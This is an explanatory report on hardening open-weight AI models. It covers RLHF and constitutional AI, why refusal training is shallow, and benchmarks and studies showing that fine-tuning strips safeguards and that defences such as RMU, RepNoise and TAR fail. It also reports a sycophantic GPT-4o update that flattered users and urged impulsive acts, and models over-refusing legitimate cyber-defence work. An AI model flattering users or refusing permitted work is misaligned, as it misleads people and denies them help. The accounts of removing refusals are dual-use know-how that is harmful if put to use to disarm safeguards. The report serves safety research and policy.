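# Hardening Open-Weight AI Models Against Misuse, and Which Misuses Justify Restricted Release

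## What does publishing a model's weights give away?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a website or an app. The models behind ChatGPT are mostly closed. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. They trail the best closed models by a narrowing margin.

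The same model can draft both honest and fraudulent invoices, and for some years developers and governments have argued over what happens when hostile users have the model's weights. One question is whether hardening, which means anything a developer does to a model before release to make it less helpful for misuse, lasts once strangers can alter the model. If it doesn't, the other question is which kinds of misuse are grave enough to justify withholding the weights. Both questions depend on exactly what a developer gives away by publishing them.

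### The file, and two ways of running it

A language model is an arithmetic procedure that takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The procedure is short to write down and widely known. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they determine whether the model writes working software or gibberish. During training, a computer runs the procedure over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with what actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. When training ends, the weights are fixed and fit in an ordinary file.

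Publishing a model's weights gives away the result of expensive training, so the recipient pays only to run the model, which costs far less. OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 65 gigabytes. Training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or some 240 years on a single chip. Running it takes one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Larger open models need specialised hardware, but users can rent it.

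When someone uses a closed model, each request goes to computers the developer controls, where the developer can read it, block it, record it and link it to an account. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without any connection to the developer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists three places to run a downloaded model: the user's own hardware, a general cloud provider, and a company that specialises in hosting models. By default, the developer does not observe use in any of them. A specialised host knows which models it is running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with it, but a user with something to hide has good reason to go elsewhere.

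Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters until the drafts follow the house style. The model keeps most of what it learned earlier, while the new examples shift its habits and sometimes add knowledge. The developer cannot control which examples a downloader picks. Hostile fine-tuning is a form of tampering, the altering of a model's parameters or internal activity to remove safeguards or add abilities. Closed models can also be exposed to tampering, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several published demonstrations of tampering used such services. However, the developer of a closed model sets the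 terms of the service and can stop offering it.

The same freedoms are the reason to publish weights at all. A bank or a hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending confidential records to another company. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists privacy, lower cost and greater control as the drivers of adoption. Users can adapt a model to languages and trades that its developer neglected. Researchers can examine its inner workings and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas closed developers regularly retire theirs. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Publication also spreads power, since the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable for everyone who uses it. A market with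 few suppliers also leaves many products exposed to the same faults. Kapoor and colleagues' main caveats are that weights without the training data support only part of this research, and that open developers generally lack the user feedback that closed developers use to improve their models. The benefits are still large, and a case for withholding a particular model has to outweigh them.

### Which safeguards survive

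Developers of closed models usually use several protections. The table lists the common ones and what happens to each when the weights are published.

| Safeguard | In a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | The user can leave them out |
| Monitoring | The developer scans use for signs of harm | The developer sees nothing by default |
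| User bans | The developer closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Patches | The developer corrects the model for everyone at once | Old copies keep working, and users can ignore the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The developer can stop its own downloads, but existing copies remain |
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests | It survives in the file until somebody removes it |

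Of the safeguards in the table, only refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests, is contained in the weights. The developer runs the rest on machines it controls, so they aren't included in a download. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes the same distinction, and finds that external safeguards still have some use. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which helps companies that build products in good faith and guards against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but anyone else can switch it off. Licence terms that forbid harmful uses have the same weakness, because they mainly restrain people who already intended to follow them.

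A model's refusal training is released along with its weights, but people can defeat it. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes how researchers there and at FAR.AI, a non-profit security group, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. Once someone has removed a model's refusals and shared the result, others can download it without needing the skill to do the same. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face, a website where people share models, listed over 6,000 models from which somebody had removed the refusals by one particular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

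Withdrawal matters more than its single row in the table suggests, because it is the remedy for faults that nobody foresaw. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such fault, in an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Before launch, automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began to roll out the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, after two days of ordinary use, the fault was clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,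 which took around 24 hours.

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b a little over three months later. If that model had had a comparable fault, the company could have done little more than post a corrected version and ask people to switch. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access after release. Casper and colleagues, who draw the same contrast with GPT-4o, put the model's downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. Stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread, as the UK AI Security Institute observes. A safer replacement can also lead people to lose interest in the old model sooner, but neither step affects copies that people have already downloaded.

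A more drastic recall took place in 2026. On June 12, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It could obey the order this way only because the weights had not been published, since it could not have disabled copies that others had already downloaded.

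### Willingness and ability

Refusal training affects how readily a model answers harmful requests, but not how useful its answers would be. Suppose two models both refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. The first learned a good deal of accurate chemistry before it was trained to refuse, while the second never had the relevant chemistry in its training data. A tester who only types in questions may be unable to tell them apart. But once somebody trains the refusals away, the first model will give real help, while the second will give nonsense.

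In a hosted service, a developer can accept a model that is able to help with misuse but refuses to, because filters, monitoring and bans back up the refusals. Publishing the weights removes those safeguards and lets anyone who downloads the model decide whether it refuses. The developer can then still hope to limit what the model is able to do, but not what it is willing to do.

In its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warns that attackers could train the model to bypass refusals or could "directly optimize for harm", which means training it to be better at the dangerous task itself. The companion study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), calls the first of these anti-refusal training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek drew a related distinction in a risk policy published on December 3, 2026. It distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that can deceive but has no tendency to do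 so, the business reporter 刘 (2026) writes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. That distinction is sensible for a service DeepSeek controls, but it is much less reassuring about misuse of published weights, because a downloader can retrain a model's tendencies.

A user can also add to a model's abilities by fine-tuning it, though this requires suitable data, expertise and computing time, and a model with little relevant knowledge needs more training. Some misuses require only ordinary abilities. A phishing message is a persuasive email, for example, and removing the ability to write persuasive emails would spoil the model for ordinary correspondence. An ability that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is called a dual-use capability. The more closely the two uses overlap, the harder it is for a developer to remove one and keep the other.

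### What it would mean to bound a capability

Lowering a model's willingness for as long as nobody tampers with it is a modest achievement. A stronger aim would be to put a ceiling on what any user can get out of the model. The definition of such a ceiling used here is a working one, made for the present purpose and not taken from a developer or a regulator:

*A developer has bounded a capability if, for every budget a realistic attacker has, the most dangerous help obtainable from the published model, after any modification, stays below a stated level.*

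Let W be the published weights, m a modification, and c(m) the money, computing, data and skill it requires. Let H(m(W)) measure how much the modified model helps with one kind of misuse, let B be the most resources a realistic attacker has, and let L be the stated level. The capability is bounded if H(m(W)) < L for every m with c(m) ≤ B. This also covers attackers with fewer resources, since B is enough for any modification they can make. Refusals affect whether this condition holds only if removing them requires more than B.

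The word "any" makes this hard to establish, because one successful attack within the budget refutes a claimed bound, while failed attacks only make it more believable. Without the limit to realistic budgets, the definition would be impossible to meet. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make the work onerous. An attacker with a couple of million chip-hours could also train a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch, without using published weights. A bound is therefore informative only for budgets well below what training from scratch requires.

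Published copies persist while computing gets cheaper and tampering methods improve, so a budget too small for dangerous tampering on the day of release may be enough two years later. A developer would have to allow for that in advance. The definition also does not account for marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what other models and tools already allow. A model might exceed L and add little danger if equally dangerous models were already in circulation.

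Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI ran the closest thing to an actual test of a bound on what a modified model can do. Its staff played the attacker, using the company's own training tools to fine-tune the model for hacking and for biological and chemical tasks, to see whether it would reach the level that OpenAI's safety framework labels "High". An internal advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach that level. The test was well designed in that it used a stated level and an attacker better equipped than most real ones. But one team tried only a sample of possible modifications, using the methods of mid-2025, so the result is evidence for a bound at that date but does not prove one.

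DeepSeek's December policy turns a similar idea into a rule for release. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company compares each new model with existing ones, separately for every area of risk. If a model matches or exceeds the frontier, DeepSeek may not publish the weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its red lines. It is unclear how firmly the rule stands, because the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), noticed on December 4 that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website a day after it went up. The policy also requires DeepSeek to test open-weight candidates without the hosted service's safeguards. This removes the filters but does not by itself remove the model's refusals, so a model could do well on such a test just by refusing.

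## What do RLHF and RLAIF change, and does it last once others hold the weights?

A model that passes a safety test by refusing has usually learned to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or through RLAIF, a variant in which an AI model replaces some of the human judges. Both come after pretraining, the long phase in which the model learns to predict text, and use a little more computing to shape how it answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a million billion operations a second for a day), while the largest RLHF run took 60, less than two per cent as much. People preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

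### Comparisons, a reward model and optimisation

About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine machine-written answers for each of about 33,000 requests. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred answer and a rejected one.

From these pairs the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. It takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, r. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

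−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the reward model is predicting a coin toss. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, it is predicting that people will choose that answer about 88% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so r summarises a rather noisy set of tastes.

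In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them without human review, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The procedure trains a model toward whatever the judges reward, whether or not that is safe. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, and in most cases their model followed instructions even if that could lead to harm. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but much more toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be toxic. They acknowledged that a model that follows its users' intentions better is also easier to misuse. Refusal training uses the same procedure, but the judges prefer answers that decline harmful requests.

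### What the optimisation leaves in place

The algorithm does not simply pursue the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the full objective as

J(θ) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, which assigns a probability to every possible text x, and π_θ is the model in training, with weights θ. E[r(x)] is the average reward of the texts π_θ writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π_θ has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log(π_θ(x)/π₀(x)) over the texts π_θ writes, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The developer sets β, which is how much extra reward is needed to offset each unit of drift.

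Without the second term, the ideal model would write only the single highest-scoring text. Researchers have seen milder forms of this collapse in practice, in which the writing becomes repetitive and less fluent. Ouyang and colleagues used the penalty for a related reason, to stop the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

With the penalty, the objective has an exact solution:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

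where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a line. Substituting π\* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π\*). The first part does not depend on the model in training, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π_θ equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for AI agents that act over many steps.

The best trained model is therefore the starting model with its probabilities reweighted. Suppose the starting model, asked for something harmful, answers 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time, and suppose every refusal earns 8β more reward than any harmful answer. The odds of getting an answer shrink by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, so the trained model answers roughly once in 2,000 attempts and looks like a different model to a tester. But the reweighting reduces every harmful answer's probability by the same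 factor. If a correct answer was three times as likely as a garbled one before training, it still is among the few answers that get through, so the model retains the information that distinguishes the two.

The formula describes an ideal end point, which real training only approaches. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. The KL term also averages over what the trained model writes, so an answer the model has almost stopped giving hardly counts, and the term does not actively protect dangerous knowledge. It is safer to conclude that neither term does much to push training toward destroying that knowledge. According to Casper and colleagues, models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and researchers have found it hard to remove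 afterwards.

### Replacing the human judges

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known form of RLAIF, a two-stage method developed at Anthropic. The first stage began with a model that had been trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, and that often gave harmful answers when asked. The researchers gave it 182,831 requests designed to provoke such answers, most of them written by another model. They then told it to criticise its own answer against a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer accordingly. After four rounds per request, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

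In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful request. A separate model received both answers and a principle, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say, and estimated the probability that each answer was better. These probabilities replaced human comparisons about harm, but the researchers still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained one reward model on both sets of data, then continued as in RLHF.

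Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained entirely on human feedback. The new models also explained their objections instead of giving stock refusals. Some of their advantage in these ratings arose because the researchers asked crowdworkers to favour answers that were not evasive, whereas the older human judgements had rewarded evasion. With too much training, the model scolded users or added the same reassuring phrases to most answers.

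Replacing human judges with a model makes the training cheaper to revise, because a developer can reword a principle and generate new labels without hiring anyone. It also makes the training easier to inspect, because outsiders can read 16 principles more easily than tens of thousands of private rankings. But RLAIF applies the same optimisation to the same pretrained model. It might produce better-judged refusals than RLHF, but the mechanism gives no reason to expect them to be harder to remove.

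### What refusal training achieves while it lasts

Refusal training does make a difference when people use a model unmodified. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, reported a pilot test in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. His team graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorist activity. The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in around 80% of those concerning explosives. Two of the models, from which other people had removed the refusals, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

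Someone who asks for harmful help once, on impulse, will often get nothing from a model whose safety training is intact. The training also spares ordinary users some unwanted abuse and bad advice. But the protection is inconsistent even before anyone modifies the weights. In 15% of cases, the models' responses included a warning that the request was dangerous and then the requested content. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, with the technical content unchanged. Hadley's team asked each question once, without following up, so a persistent user would probably have got further.

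Refusals also hinder legitimate users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studies how models treat network defenders, using requests from a real, sanctioned cyber-defence competition. The models refused some legitimate defensive work, and defenders who said their work was authorised did not reliably get fewer refusals and sometimes got more. A defender with an open-weight model can remove the refusals or download a copy without them, so the thousands of stripped models in circulation are not a count of malicious users.

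### Why the training is shallow

Researchers have looked for the source of the weakness in the network's internals, the wording of its answers, and the amount of data used in each stage of training.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studies models small enough, and tasks simple enough, to trace what fine-tuning changes inside the network. One model learned in pretraining to count how often the letter *a* appears in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings in which *b* appeared exactly once more than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. After fine-tuning, it did badly at counting *a*, but the ability came back when the researchers removed between 5 and 15 of its neurons. They could also read the count of *a* from the model's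 internal activity. They use the term "wrapper" for the small addition that sits on top of the old ability and hides it.

The same group ran a test closer to ordinary language, using models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned the models in six different ways to stop writing plot twists. The two most thorough attempts reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same rate as in a comparison model that had seen no twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained all the models to write twists again. After 30 steps, the two models that had originally learned twists used them in 56% and 44% of stories, compared with 31% for the comparison model. This advantage had disappeared by 3,000 steps. The suppressed ability therefore returned faster than a new one formed, but the head start was moderate. The result suggests how refusals might work in a large model but does not establish it, because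 these were toy models and the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning instead of RLHF.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied two safety-trained chat models that are now old, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. Given 330 harmful requests, each model began its answer with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot", more than 96% of the time. Each model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) differed sharply from those of its pretrained version over the first few tokens of an answer, and much less after that. The pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Making its answers begin with an apology and a refusal cut that figure to 2.1%, almost as large a reduction as the full safety training achieved.

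The safeguard is also fragile because it depends on an answer's opening words. Once an answer got past its opening without a refusal, the safety-trained models' chance of continuing harmfully rose from near zero to over 50%. A very short run of hostile fine-tuning raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% and changed the probabilities of the opening words most.

RLHF encourages this shortcut because the reward model scores only what the language model writes. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely writes the middle of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes what it would say there. Human demonstrations leave the same gap because people don't naturally write answers that start to help with a crime and then break off to refuse. The KL penalty may also encourage the shortcut, since changing only a few words can earn the reward while keeping that penalty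 small.

Later work suggests that developers can lengthen this effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of training roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe answers in three models, and that the improvement persisted well beyond the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal activity, measured at certain marker tokens, separates harmful from harmless text more and more clearly as an answer goes on, so the model apparently has the information it would need to stop halfway. Both findings are encouraging for defense against people who manipulate a model's input or the start of its answer. They provide less evidence about defense against people who retrain the model, because a refusal that extends further into the answer still depends on weights that retraining can change.

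A third explanation, from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, concerns the quantity of data. They compare a trained model to springs joined end to end. Each body of training data is a spring, and the more data there is, the stiffer the spring. If someone pulls on the chain, the loosest spring stretches most. In their formula, the size of a dataset multiplied by the change in the model's fit to it is the same for every dataset:

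|D₁| · Δ₁ = |D₂| · Δ₂

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the safety data, a small disturbance worsens the model's fit to the safety data 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Further fine-tuning is one such disturbance, so it moves the model back towards what it learned in pretraining.

Ji and colleagues tested this by giving models different amounts of safe training, from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, followed by a small amount of unsafe training. Models with more safe training started with better scores, but their scores then fell faster. The decline levelled off after the steep initial drop. The drop was steeper in models with more pretraining data and, among versions of Qwen with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, in larger models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses this theory to explain why some training examples do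 more damage than others. According to the paper, the most harmful examples are those where the safety-trained model's prediction is furthest from the answer given.

Another experiment by Ji and colleagues is less convincing. They saved a model at successive stages of fine-tuning and found that training it back to an earlier stage was easier than training it forward to a later one, for every model and dataset they tried. But the later version had already trained on the earlier stage's material, which may be the only reason going back was easier. Their proof also assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data, and they lacked the resources to test the theory across all of pretraining and safety training.

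The three explanations are compatible, and all imply that a modest amount of retraining should remove refusals. They differ on whether more safety training would help. The spring theory implies that a model with more safety training would lose more of its safety when retrained, while Qi and colleagues found that training a model to recover partway through a harmful answer made it more robust to several common attacks. The experiments do not settle this, because one group varied the number of safety examples and the other changed their kind.

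### How far every model can be pushed

The broadest evidence on what happens after tampering comes from *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a University of Waterloo and FAR.AI test of 21 models. The team designed it because earlier studies used attacks and measurements too different for their results to be compared. Developers of defences often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but independent testers found that the best withstood several hundred.

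The 21 models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They included pretrained models, their chat versions and five versions of one Llama model with added defences against tampering. The researchers tampered with each model in nine ways. Most were deliberate attempts to produce harmful behaviour, but two were harmless fine-tuning of the sort an ordinary business might do. For each model and kind of tampering, they ran 40 trials to find the most damaging version, as a determined attacker would.

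They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that rates each one from 0 to 1 based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. They counted a result only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10% from its original value, because crude tampering can produce a model that agrees to everything but can do very little. Without this limit, tampering lowered one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

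Even with the limit in place, the worst result for all 21 models was above 0.74. For the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defences, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The model's family and size made little difference, and the added defences did not prevent this outcome.

The benchmark also shows that post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes RLHF, can make a tampered model more useful to an attacker. After tampering, chat versions of Llama 3 usually scored higher on harmfulness than the pretrained models they came from. The two refused at similar rates, but the chat versions gave better answers, apparently because they could still write clearly and follow instructions after the refusals were gone. Post-training doesn't always add this risk, since the post-trained versions of Qwen's newer models scored somewhat lower than their pretrained versions.

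A high StrongREJECT score means that an answer is willing, specific and convincing, not that following it would work. A fluent but wrong recipe for a weapon could score well, and the 10% limit guards only against a general loss of ability. The benchmark therefore provides strong evidence that refusals fail, but much weaker evidence about uplift, the extra success a person would have at the harmful task. Hossain and colleagues also tested only safeguards that work by refusal, not models that never learned the dangerous subject.

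The main experiments stopped at 8 billion parameters, far below the size of the leading open-weight models, but preliminary tests included larger ones. After hostile fine-tuning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. Hadley's article for CTC at West Point reports that researchers in 2023 reduced the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about one per cent for less than $200, so the safeguard did not limit what the model could do.

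The evidence is less certain for the very largest models. Hadley reports that refusals become harder to remove as models grow, and that at the frontier, trying to remove them can measurably degrade the model or change its behaviour in other ways. Researchers have still demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion, 350 times as many as the largest models in the main TamperBench experiments. Its developer released the weights on July 27, 2026, and Hadley found no public evidence on whether its refusals are harder to remove.

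The evidence so far supports only the claim that some tampering methods do some damage to some large models. Refusal training would place a real limit on misuse of frontier models if tampering always ruined them, but a slightly damaged frontier model may still be more capable than an intact small one. Some leading open models also refuse so little from the start that an attacker has hardly anything to remove.

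### Losing safeguards by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness scores, with minimal loss of ability. For the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3, the average score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks.

A thin safeguard makes such accidents likely. Jain and colleagues warned that training on an apparently unrelated task could remove a wrapper if the task used the ability underneath. The evidence on opening words suggests another way the safeguard could be lost. A typical business dataset consists of requests and compliant answers, with hardly any refusals, so training on it makes the model more likely to begin by complying, whatever the request.

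Fine-tuning a model on a hospital's discharge letters could make it write excellent letters but also answer questions the original would have declined. The staff might not notice, because they would test only the letters. This may do little harm if only doctors use the model. But if the hospital later puts it behind a public chat window, patients will be using a system whose safeguards no one has checked since the download.

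An honest user such as the hospital can repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning and run a separate filter on the model's inputs and outputs. Qi and colleagues also devised a fine-tuning method that limits changes to the first few words of an answer, which made the refusals more persistent. But the method is optional, and an attacker with the same weights can fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.

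## Can safety training be made to survive tampering?

An attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model has to start from the weights its developer published. Several research groups have tried to exploit this by looking for weights that work normally but are hard to retrain for harm. They usually measure tamper resistance in training steps, each of which runs a batch of the attacker's examples through the model and adjusts the weights once.

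In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues report that inventors of defences claim resistance to thousands of hostile examples or more, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps. They also report that ordinary safety fine-tuning and unlearning consistently fail within dozens of steps. Defences that last longer tend to leave the model with much less general knowledge and fluency.

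### Erasing or scrambling dangerous knowledge

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. The developer collects text on the dangerous subject and trains the model to predict it badly, while also training on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. A common method called RMU changes the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. It pushes the activity that dangerous text produces towards random values, so that later layers receive little useful information.

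Circuit breaking, mainly a defence against manipulative prompts, also changes the model's internal activity. The developer trains the model until harmful requests produce activity at right angles to what they produced before. Later layers should then no longer receive the pattern that led to harmful answers.

Representation noising, or RepNoise, was designed to resist hostile fine-tuning. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), its training aims to make the model worse at predicting harmful text, preserve its performance on harmless tasks, and push its activity on harmful text towards random noise in every layer. *Representation Noising* (2024) describes the last aim as removing the mutual information between the activity and the harmful text, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If it were zero, an attacker would find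 nothing useful inside the model and would have to teach it the subject from scratch.

These methods can make a model appear to lack dangerous knowledge as long as no one tampers with it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) measured this with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to the dangerous material rather than the material itself, and guessing gets 25% of them right. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with no added defence scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions. RMU reduced that to 31.2%, but hostile fine-tuning brought it back to 64.9% on average. In a separate test of refusals after tampering, attempts to get harmful answers from a model with circuit breaking succeeded 84.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same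 model with ordinary refusal training.

RepNoise's developers made a much stronger claim. They reported that a model with the defence still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, though they acknowledged that more aggressive training could break it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on the developers' published model, shuffling the training examples but changing nothing else, and ran each attack five times. The original figures fell within the range of the new results. But in two of the three versions of the attack, the most harmful run left the model almost as harmful as one that had never had the defence.

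Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the RepNoise model on a small set of entirely harmless examples, and it largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. These examples could not have taught it the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. RepNoise had apparently hidden it, much as fine-tuning hid the ability to count letters in Jain and colleagues' toy models.

Some researchers have tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures instead of removing the true information. Casper and colleagues report that such edits do not yet generalise reliably and can disturb the model's other beliefs.

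### Rehearsing the attack

*Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposed that developers simulate the attack during training and adjust the weights until it works poorly. It aimed only to increase the computing, data and talent that a harmful adaptation requires, as a supplement to access controls. This early method was for small language models of an older type. Tamirisa and colleagues extended the idea to modern chat models with a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance).

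TAR starts from a model that already has some safeguard, such as unlearning, and looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. L_TR is a penalty that is high when the attacked model does well on the dangerous subject, and E averages it over many simulated attacks. L_retain is a penalty on the model before any attack, and it rises if the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text or if its internal activity on that text drifts from where it began. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂ to balance the two penalties. The goal is a model that is useful as released but remains useless for harm after an attack.

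In the inner loop of the training, the simulated attacker trains the model on the dangerous subject for 64 steps. In the outer loop, the developer measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights once to make the next attack less successful. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times. Calculating that adjustment exactly would require tracing how each change to the starting weights alters all 64 steps of the attack, which takes a great deal of computation. TAR approximates it by working out which change would most improve the attacked weights and applying that change to the original ones.

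The results depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. The earlier method rewarded a high error for the attacker. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding entropy, which is high when the model is unsure what word comes next, worked better. The attacked model eventually stayed uncertain through all 64 steps.

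TAR was tested against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. After these attacks, the model's average scores were 35.2% on biosecurity, 27.1% on chemical security and 28.6% on cybersecurity, fairly close to guessing. But even before any attack, TAR had lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It also did much less to preserve refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers still succeeded.

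The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues reran three of the paper's own 1,000-step attacks, with five random variations of each. In the most successful run of each attack, the model's biosecurity score rose above 60%, close to its score before TAR. Fine-tuning on material that TAR was never meant to remove also restored much of the dangerous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues thank several of the testers for discussions in a revised version, which claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

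Qi and colleagues also investigated why TAR sometimes worked. In the attacks that failed, the first few changes to the weights were enormous, and the researchers suspect that these changes wrecked the model. When training was stable at the start, most of the knowledge came back. If they are right, TAR's simulated attacks had trained the model to break down under certain kinds of attack.

### Why claims and tests diverge

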